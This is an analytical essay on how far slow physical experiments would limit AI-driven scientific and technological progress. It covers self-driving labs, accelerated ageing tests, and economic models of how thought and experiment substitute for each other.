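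Code also specifies almost everything about an AI experiment, so a researcher can change one line and run it again. Physical experiments are harder to control, because a chemist's powder may contain an unknown impurity and a biologist's cells may behave differently next month. AI systems have also read a huge amount of code and writing about AI, but less about failed chemistry experiments, which chemists rarely publish. In medicine, more efficient experiments help little if the tests don't reliably predict what happens in patients.

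A more intelligent system may still be able to do without many experiments in other sciences. Chemists can test only a few of the possible conditions for a reaction, and Raccuglia and colleagues' model already chose conditions better than experienced chemists did. A modest gain in efficiency would also be worth more where each experiment takes months.

The British research agency ARIA tested whether AI can discover unfamiliar laws and reported the results in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It created five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system had up to 24 hours to design experiments, use simulated instruments and submit a theory. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology,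 physics or genetics. Each score was the best of three attempts, with no deduction for false rules the AI proposed.

Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models have since come out. The AI could not recall the laws from its training data because they were invented. But the simulated instruments never needed repair, and the worlds contained only what their designers had put in them.

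TasteVal also gave the models their problems, whereas scientists have to decide which questions are worth testing. AI seems weaker at choosing questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Such choices are hard to score because good researchers disagree about them. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77 per cent of the time.

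### Learning from less data

Today's AI systems typically need far more examples than a person does to learn a new skill. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that once AI does most AI research, it could fix this weakness through work done entirely in data centres, by inventing a learning algorithm at least as efficient as the human brain. It would then need only about as much data on each job as a person learns from, which companies could gather in a few months.

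The argument relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess is of little use for Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both with the same learning algorithm. The human brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet it can learn string theory. An algorithm developed on virtual tasks might therefore work well on real ones. Forethought accepts that shortages of data would slow AI research itself. For example, AI learned existing techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, which new techniques would lack.

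Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, replies that even a superb learning algorithm is useless without relevant data. Programmers have left a huge public record of their work, but for most jobs there is only advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Simulation can't supply facts that don't exist yet, such as which of several new products customers will prefer after trying them.

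Reed also doubts that an AI in a data centre could tell which of several learning algorithms is best without testing them on real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An isolated AI might keep improving its test scores without getting better at anything else. This objection seems too strong, because the AI could hide part of an existing scientific dataset from each algorithm and see which one best predicts the hidden part. Forethought also expects it to have some real tasks to practise on. But it could learn little from such checks about kinds of work that nobody has recorded.

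Forethought's case is strongest for jobs that people already know how to do. A new employee can learn to handle insurance claims from a few hundred examples, so an equally efficient AI could too, and its copies could share what they learned. But in discovery, no expert has the answer to pass on. Medical researchers already learn as efficiently as humans can, and they still need 3,200 people to detect the small effect of the blood pressure drug in a trial with two separate groups. A better learning algorithm might help them design a smaller trial or predict the patients' blood pressure, but it could not work out the drug's effect from records of people who never took it or a similar drug.

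## How fast can physical experiments be made to run?

Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments, but somebody still has to run the rest. How long that takes depends on the number of serial rounds and on the cycle time, which is the time one round takes from design to result. If every round takes equally long,

$$\text{total time} = \text{number of rounds} \times \text{cycle time}$$

### More tests or shorter tests

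Suppose a glue maker wants to find the lowest dose of hardener that keeps a wooden beam's joints intact in damp air. There are 1,000 possible doses, and each test joint has to spend a month in a damp chamber. With one joint at a time, the maker can test the middle dose, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeat. This takes ten rounds. With more joints per round, the maker can divide the range into more parts each time:

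| Joints tested at once | Rounds | Total time with a one-month test | Total time with a one-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 1 month | 1 week |

Testing extra joints saves time only by reducing the number of rounds, and each further saving requires many more joints. If the number of rounds is fixed, a faster test still saves time because it shortens every round, but a bigger chamber does not.

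Researchers often can't reduce the number of rounds of experiments because they don't yet know what the next question will be. Malina's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* gives the example of a cell culture that fails to grow. The cause might be a badly prepared medium, an ingredient added at the wrong time or uneven temperatures in the incubator. Each round of tests can take days and rule out only one of these.

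### Robots that work through the night

A self-driving laboratory automates the whole round of experiments, including choosing the next ones. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water using light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, adjusting ten variables, and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with. According to LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, it worked for 172 of the 192 hours, an average of 15 minutes per experiment.

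Much of the gain from robots comes from their longer working hours. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang et al., 2026) reports that a robot arm in a Chinese laboratory tests 40 to 45 water samples a day, while a skilled person tests 12 to 15. The arm moves at about human speed, so each test takes about as long as it does by hand.

Making samples faster may not help much if measuring them is slow. Langner, Häse and colleagues (2019) built a robotic platform, described in *Beyond Ternary OPV*, that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day for plastic solar cells. But to test how well a film withstands sunlight, they had to leave it under bright lamps for 18 hours.

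Langner and colleagues searched for stable blends of four materials, first by testing 1,041 compositions chosen in advance. In a second search, software chose four compositions at a time based on the results so far. After 15 rounds, or 60 compositions, it had found blends about as stable as the best of the 1,041. In simulated repeats, the software needed an average of 27 compositions, and the researchers say this accelerates discovery about 33 times.

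That figure counts samples, though, and testing everything can take less time. At four compositions a day, 27 take a week. At the 288 samples a day that Langner and colleagues give for the larger search, 1,041 take less than four days. The software is faster when there are many blends to study, because it can work on 16 at once. It can finish 15 rounds for all of them in 15 days, whereas the larger search would take 58 days.

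Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed such comparisons and found that the software typically needed a sixth as many experiments. This figure counts experiments, so it is also a poor measure of time. Most of the studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, and a good chemist would probably do better than random choice.

### Six rounds in six months

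OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to make protein production cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that cell-free synthesis uses the protein-making machinery from inside cells, so nobody has to wait for living cells to make the protein. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

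*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that an autonomous laboratory driven by GPT-5 tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698.

Those six months contained only six rounds. A reaction usually took about 20 hours, so six in a row would take five days. The robots also had to prepare and measure hundreds of plates of samples, and reactions sometimes ran up to ten hours too long because the laboratory was busy. People replaced solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. The last three rounds took two months, about 20 days each, so rounds could become much shorter before the reaction time is the limit.

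The human improvements also make it hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, just after the team introduced the better DNA and cell extract. The team had also given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record.

### What still goes wrong

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, Scientific American, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops. The robots can't always restart it, so an alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

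Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This speed doesn't guarantee correct conclusions, and the laboratory's 2023 paper on new materials needed a correction after outside researchers questioned its claims.

Long unattended runs require very reliable machines. Benjamin Burger, who built the Liverpool robot, told LabOnline that making the system robust was the biggest challenge. If each of the robot's 688 experiments took ten manipulations and one manipulation in a thousand failed, it would have failed about seven times in eight days.

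Software makes mistakes too. Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed. In one, a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in each reaction, so no protein formed. Such faults should become rarer as the equipment and software improve.

### Delays that robots can't remove

Other delays are intrinsic to the process under study. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that Genki Kanda and colleagues used to find better ways to turn stem cells into retinal cells. Because cells take a long time to develop, the robot tested 143 sets of conditions in 111 days, or about 1.3 a day, whereas the Liverpool robot averaged 86 experiments a day.

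Just growing the cells for an experiment can take weeks. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell can become a million in 20 doublings, or about seven hours. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so the same growth takes nearly three weeks. Malina estimates that a full round of experiments with mice takes at least two to four weeks.

Crystals also need time to grow. Chip makers pull silicon crystals out of molten silicon at roughly a millimetre a minute, so a two-metre crystal takes more than a day. If they pull too fast, the heat released as the silicon solidifies can't escape quickly enough, and defects form.

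Plant breeders can usually run only one or two field trials of a crop each year. In 2018 researchers reported growing up to six generations of wheat a year under lamps that stayed on for 22 hours a day. The method speeds up breeding, but it doesn't show how a new variety will cope with a dry summer.

Large instruments take years to build. The particle physics laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first sent particles around it in 2008. Most of that time went to engineering and funding, so faster construction and more money could shorten it, unlike the time a cell takes to divide.

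Researchers can sometimes avoid an intrinsic delay by changing the method. Biologists used to need a crystal to determine the shape of most proteins. With cryo-electron microscopy, they can instead freeze the proteins in a thin layer of ice and photograph them. The work with GPT-5 similarly avoided growing a new batch of cells for each mixture. But a researcher who wants to know whether a drug slows the growth of human cells has to give the cells time to grow.

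### Ageing parts with heat

Escobar and Meeker note in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2006) that a satellite's builders may have only eight months to test parts that should last 10 or 15 years. Engineers therefore try to make parts wear out faster, for example by using them more often. A washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week will reach the same number of loads in about 10 months at 112 a week. This assumes that only the number of loads matters, which would be wrong if the bearing also rusted between loads.

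For parts that age through chemical reactions, engineers can use heat. A reaction has to cross an energy barrier, called the activation energy, and it crosses more often at higher temperatures. A hot test therefore ages the part faster than normal use by a factor of

$$\exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

E is the activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10^-5 electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvins. Suppose E is 0.7 electronvolts and the part normally runs at 55°C, or 328 kelvins. A test at 125°C, or 398 kelvins, ages it about 78 times as fast. So 1,000 hours of testing (six weeks) ages the part as much as 78,000 hours of normal use (about nine years).

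The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. The same test is equivalent to only 2.6 years if the activation energy is really 0.5 electronvolts, and to 31 years if it is 0.9 electronvolts.

The calculation also assumes that the part fails in the same way in the test as in use. Suppose a part can fail through corrosion, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, or through a leaking seal, with one of 0.3:

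| Temperature | Time until corrosion | Time until the seal leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 125°C (test) | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| 85°C | 9,800 hours | 8,000 hours |
| 55°C (use) | 78,000 hours | 19,000 hours |

At 125°C, every part corrodes before its seal can leak, so engineers see only corrosion and predict that the part will last nine years. In use, its seal leaks after little more than two years.

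To check the assumption, engineers can test at several temperatures and take the failed parts apart. Tests closer to normal conditions are more trustworthy but take longer. In this case, a test at 85°C would reveal the leaking seal, but only after 11 months.

Harsh tests can also cause failures that would never happen in use. Escobar and Meeker cite a manufacturer's costly effort to eliminate one such failure. They warn that a formula can fit the test results very well and still give nonsensical predictions for normal conditions. Engineers therefore rely on a good understanding of the failure or on long experience with similar parts, but they may have neither for a new material.

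### Faster organisms and smaller samples

Researchers can also study a substitute that changes faster than the thing they care about. A drug trial, for example, can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. The worm *C. elegans* lives for about three weeks, so testing whether a treatment lengthens its life takes about a month. The same test takes two to three years in mice and could take most of a century in people. But worms can be a poor guide to the size of an effect in mammals. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues reported a mutation that doubled the worms' lifespan, and similar mutations have lengthened the lives of mice much less. Worms are also a poor guide to whether a treatment causes cancer, because most cells in an adult worm's body no longer divide.

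Small samples can save time because heat and moisture travel a shorter distance through them. The time wood takes to dry grows roughly as the square of its thickness. If a beam 10 centimetres thick takes a year to dry, a board of the same wood 1 centimetre thick takes about four days. However, the outside of a thick beam shrinks while the inside is still wet, which can crack the beam. The thin board dries more evenly and may not crack.

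Smith and colleagues had a similar problem in their work with GPT-5. Their robots tested thousands of mixtures at once in plates with 384 tiny wells. The previous record mixture makes nearly ten times as much protein per litre in a 2-millilitre tube as in one of these wells, probably because more oxygen reaches the liquid in the tube. Of the six best new mixtures the team lists, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes made the least in the wells. The team therefore had to retest the most promising mixtures in tubes, partly by hand.

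### Reading the human genome

Better tools can remove a limit on experimental speed that looks permanent. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. Its machines could read only a few hundred letters of each DNA fragment, and technicians did much of the work by hand. The project spent much of its early effort on chromosome maps, smaller genomes and better equipment, and by late 1998 it had finished only about 6 per cent of the human sequence.

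New machines then read 96 samples at a time with little human help. The project had a draft of about 90 per cent of the genome by June 2000 and announced in April 2003, two years early, that it was finished, although other researchers completed the most difficult 8 per cent in 2022. The rival company Celera used computation to skip the physical step of first mapping where each piece of DNA belonged. It read random fragments and had computers fit them together by their overlaps, with some help from the public project's data.

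The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Sequencing a person's genome now costs less than $1,000, and in 2022 a team at Stanford sequenced one in about five hours.

DNA sequencing was unusually easy to speed up with better tools. Laboratories could read millions of fragments in parallel because no fragment depended on the result of another, and they didn't have to wait for a person to grow or fall ill. Studies of how a gene affects health in old age don't have these advantages.

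Malina argues that biologists accept slow work too readily and that many of their tools could still become much faster. Newer methods join pieces of DNA in one step instead of several, and a company now sequences small rings of DNA overnight for $15 each. A robotic system called PRANCE evolves proteins with little human labor. Other delays, such as waiting days for a supplier to quote a price, have nothing to do with biology.

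### When instruments become scarce

Several papers from 2026 argue that access to the physical world will limit science once AI makes reasoning abundant. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer can take almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls the change a "scarcity inversion". In its hypothetical example, AI systems propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment. Simulations reduce these to 40, the programme chooses six to make, and only two can be scheduled on the instrument needed to test them.

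DeBardeleben accepts the objection that a more capable AI would also choose better experiments, but replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that physical tests will stay expensive without major investment in laboratories. It proposes markets in which AI systems and human scientists would trade for scarce resources such as laboratory access.

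How scarce access becomes will depend on the instrument. The hardware for the water-testing robot that Liu and colleagues describe costs about $10,000, so a laboratory that needs more tests can buy more robots. But it also needs reliable networks, computers and data storage, which many laboratories in poorer countries lack. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and disposable equipment, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in robotic laboratories.

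A particle accelerator or a large telescope is much harder to duplicate, and many more good proposals would mostly lengthen the queue. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would gain from a greater emphasis on large facilities, but the problem is real. He recommends reserving some instrument time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of a programme. Otherwise AI systems might efficiently use all the available time to refine one mistaken idea.

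## How much does physical testing slow technology developed by AI?

Suppose engineers take ten years to develop a new product. They spend four of those years thinking, which here includes designing, calculating, analysing results and deciding what to try next. The other six years go on twelve rounds of tests, each of which takes six months and depends on the result of the last. So

$$\text{total time} = \text{thinking time} + \text{number of serial rounds} \times \text{cycle time}$$

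If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take six years:

| What AI changes | Thinking | Tests | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 12 × 6 months | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 12 × 6 months | 6 years | 1.7 |
| It also halves the number of rounds | 0 | 6 × 6 months | 3 years | 3.3 |
| It also makes each round three times as fast | 0 | 6 × 2 months | 1 year | 10 |

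Better tests also give only a limited speedup unless thinking gets faster too. If the tests took one year but people still needed four years to think, the project would take five years, half as long as before.

The limit in the second row is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a share s of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can become at most 1/s times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to the human judgement that AI-assisted work still requires. It also notes that physical tests add a separate delay, which may be the larger one in drug discovery.

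In the law, s is fixed, but an AI can reduce it by choosing better experiments and building faster instruments. The possible reduction varies by field, because some questions need a minimum number of tests and human cells divide only about once a day. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten the ten-year project to about five weeks, which is too short for one of the two-month rounds in the last row.

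The formula describes a single project. A country with a thousand times as many researchers could run far more projects at once and launch far more products each year, without finishing any single project sooner. Running projects in parallel helps less when one technology requires another to be developed first, as magnets made from superconducting tape required the tape.

### When thought needs experiments

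Economists usually work with amounts of thought and experiment instead of time. Let C be the amount of thought that goes into research and P the amount of physical experiment, and count today's amount of each as 1. One common formula for research output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/C + 0.5/P}$$

If the number of experiments stays the same, ten times as much thought raises output to 1.8 times its original level. A thousand times as much thought raises it to 1.998 times, and no amount raises it above 2 times. The formula also gives the speed-up of a project that initially divides its time equally between thinking and tests, where C is how many times faster the thinking becomes and P is how many times faster the tests become.

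Thought and experiment are complements here, because each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers can replace one with the other. If thought becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments, and researchers respond by using 0.5 per cent more thought per experiment, the elasticity is 0.5, as in the formula above. If the elasticity were zero, researchers would use a fixed number of hours of thought per experiment, whatever the relative price.

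The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for what happens when one input becomes unlimited and the others stay the same. If that input accounts for a share s of spending today and the elasticity σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

They apply this to tasks across the whole economy. For research, it gives these limits on what unlimited thought could achieve:

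| Elasticity | If thought is half of research spending | If thought is 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times today's output | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | about 51,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

So people who disagree slightly about the elasticity can disagree enormously about AI. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy, but the right figure for research may be different. The elasticity probably also depends on how long researchers have to adapt. Even a clever biologist can do little to speed up cells that need another week to grow, but given ten years, she might invent a method that doesn't need the cells.

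### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems collectively do as much research thinking as people. They estimate that the amount of such thinking AI can do has been growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. Even in their cautious scenario, where companies can no longer increase the computing power used to train AI, AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten-millionfold in a decade.

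MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a ten-million-fold rise in research effort to produce a smaller rise in progress, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first and duplicate one another's work when many work at once. Allowing for both, they calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for the limits that experiments and equipment impose. The resulting 10,000-fold rise is still far below a ten-million-fold one.

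Whether a further tenfold rise is enough depends on the elasticity. The paper's footnotes use a formula in which it is exactly 1:

$$\text{research effort} = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour. With no extra experiments, raising research effort 600-fold then takes about 9,300 times as much thought, so 10,000 is about right. With the same weights but a lower elasticity, it is not:

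| Elasticity | Thought needed for a 600-fold rise in research effort, with no extra experiments |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,300 times today's |
| 0.9 | about 120,000 times |
| 0.75 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough |

At 0.9 the forecast still holds, because ten million is much more than 120,000. At 0.5 it would require about 180 times as much physical experimentation, even with unlimited thought. The tenfold allowance therefore depends on the disputed assumption that thought can always make up for missing experiments.

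MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this. In another footnote, they consider a more pessimistic model, in which each extra researcher adds less than the last because the remaining work consists of experiments that must be done in sequence. In that model, a ten-millionfold increase in research effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast as today, even without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They write that the case "no longer seems clear".

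Their forecast therefore depends heavily on their other replies. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could supply most of the century's worth of advances. AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for instance, needed no physical experiments. But progress in mathematics is no substitute for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The fields that progress fastest can also come to matter less to the economy. Farming once employed a large share of American workers, but it became so productive that it now makes up less than 1 per cent of American output.

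Another reply is that researchers would use scarce experiments far better. If AI made thought abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results. AI could also search old data again and replace some experiments with simulations. All these methods substitute thought for experiments, which is a good argument for an elasticity well above zero. The argument is strongest in fields with reliable equations or plenty of measurements. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress in drug development and high-energy physics. Their last reply is that people would build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots, so P would not stay at 1.

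### Fifty to a hundred years of biology

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also forecasts a roughly tenfold speed-up, but focuses on biology, his former research field. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects biology and medicine to advance as much in the first five to ten years with such a system as they would have in 50 to 100 years without it.

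Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and hardware work only so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to understand. People impose limits through laws and habits. The fifth limit is the laws of physics. He expects most of these limits to loosen with time, because an intelligent system can develop better measuring tools or ways to learn from cells what scientists now learn from animals.

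Amodei is optimistic about biology because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Most are general tools, such as gene editing with CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes such delays as a sign that biology lacks ideas more than it lacks experiments. He also thinks many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

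The CRISPR story only partly supports him. Biologists spent some of those 25 years doing experiments to find out what the bacterial system did, and a cleverer reader of the literature in 1990 would not have had their results. An overlooked clue is also easier to recognise once somebody has shown what it led to.

Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year but is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, even though the average rate would be at least as fast. Experiments take a minimum amount of time, and some must follow others. If a round of animal experiments takes three months, one year allows only four consecutive rounds, while ten years allows forty. Researchers can test many things at once in each round, but this doesn't let them fit more rounds into the year. Liang similarly considers Amodei's estimate plausible in years but not in months, because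 some insights depend on earlier ones.

Some readers of the essay found it far too cautious. They objected that AI would not stay slightly above human level for a decade, and that much smarter systems might find ways around most of Amodei's limits. One suggested that robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Another expected that if AI beat the best human experts in 2027 and people then went as fast as possible, energy production could rise more than ten-billionfold by 2035. That would be about a million times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the machinery would have to be in space.

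Amodei had partly answered his critics in a footnote, where he expects AI to keep improving but with diminishing effect as other limits become more important. The critics are right that he can't rule out a way around any particular limit. But a forecast as large as theirs requires getting around nearly all the limits within a few years, and they didn't estimate how many rounds of testing and construction that would take.

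### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti expect much slower change. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. With their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, if machines became infinitely good at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than a fifth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

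Jones and Tonetti estimate from American data since 1950 that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. By their estimate, if businesses had moved no more tasks from people to machines after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth. However, Jones and Tonetti had to rely on ChatGPT to estimate how quickly businesses automated tasks. If the true rate was half as high, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in the private sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

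They then project that economic growth will rise from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but will approach 10 per cent by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. They call these numbers preliminary.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that little in the model is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve tasks in general, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers that can multiply quickly and AI that improves AI. Coey doubts that numbers fitted to the past 40 years or more will still hold once AI helps scientists combine old work and choose better hypotheses, but concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than modeling them.

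The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the reasoning but disagrees about the dates. It predicts general-purpose robots as capable as typical human workers around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The fastest Jones scenario it discusses reaches 13 per cent by then. The blog expects weak links to remain after 2030, but mostly in things like energy supply rather than human labour.

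In Jones and Tonetti's model, the weak links are tasks that need people. A robot that replaces a laboratory technician removes one of them, but a solar cell's 18-hour light test still takes 18 hours, and mice still need months to grow old. Slow experiments could therefore outlast the weak links in the model, though Coey's first point applies to them too. When sequencing held up the Human Genome Project, its researchers put much of their effort into making it faster. In the ten-year project, once thinking takes no time, any further gain has to come from the tests, so a sensible AI would direct its efforts there.

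### Twenty years of driving lessons

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through feedback, since better software lets them drive in more situations and collect data for further improvements. But this process took more than two decades, because developers had to keep the risk of accidents low each time they put cars on more roads.

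The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the program was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. A careful reader of the code might have noticed this, but more computing power would not have revealed it.

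For most of the two decades spent developing self-driving cars, developers had much weaker AI than today's, and people wrote and corrected the software at human speed. Slow thinking therefore contributed to the delay along with slow feedback from road tests, and nobody knows how much each contributed. A much better AI driver might have needed fewer miles of practice, but it would still have needed many miles to show that it was safe, because serious accidents are rare even among human drivers.

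Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about experiments on people and organisations. Testing a drug or an economic policy burdens the people who take part, and they argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. They add that organisations need time to adopt what others have invented. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. Invention can be fast even when adoption is slow, so their disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is partly about what counts as progress.

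### Robots that build laboratories

If thought can't replace experiments, researchers need to run more of them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how quickly AI could increase the world's capacity for physical work. At first AI would direct human workers. Forethought guesses that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple firms' output, and people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level.

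Robots would then take over building more robots. American factories and their equipment are worth about twice what the factories produce in a year, so they could in theory build a copy of themselves in about two years. Forethought's second estimate compares the value of a robot's work with the cost of making it. A humanoid robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories would slow this down and cheap AI planning would speed it up, so Forethought estimates that the first doublings would take about a year each.

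After that, doublings would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought suggests an upper limit of one doubling every few days or weeks, because fruit flies have brains and can multiply that fast. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows whether a factory that makes chips, motors and more factories could ever copy itself as fast as a fly.

Even the slower figures would change MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, which required about 180 times as much physical experimentation at an elasticity of 0.5. If the whole tenfold gain from better-directed workers went into research, just over four doublings would supply the rest, which would take about four years at one doubling a year. A century of progress in a decade might then be possible even with strong complements, but much of it would come late in the decade. Forethought likewise expects some kinds of research to speed up only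 after robots have built the equipment.

More laboratories allow more tests at once, but they don't make each test shorter. With 180 times as many mice, researchers could test 180 times as many anti-ageing drugs at once, but they would wait just as long for the first result.

### One technology at a time

All these forecasts are about progress in general or whole fields. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Its example is a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI could improve very quickly once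 it does all AI research. But the forecast also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such technologies, and few people have checked that assumption.

Epoch AI proposes that some researchers pick one technology, define it precisely, and state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The researchers would then estimate how much time or what resources these AIs would need to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double within weeks.

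The glue maker's problem shows what such an estimate might look like. Suppose a new glue must hold beams together for 30 years in damp air, and the AI developing it thinks instantly and has unlimited robots. It might need three rounds of one-month tests at high temperature to find a good recipe, then perhaps a year of tests at a milder temperature to check for slower kinds of failure that the hotter tests had missed. The total is 15 months. An AI that found the recipe in one round would save two months. Anyone who disagrees with the estimate can say which number is wrong, which is harder to do with a forecast that AI will achieve a century of progress in a decade.

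One objection is that engineers have often been wrong about future technology. Epoch AI responds with some successful predictions, which it admits to having selected. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. His calculation addressed what was physically possible, but it gave little indication of how many engines would fail in testing, information needed to estimate how long development would take.

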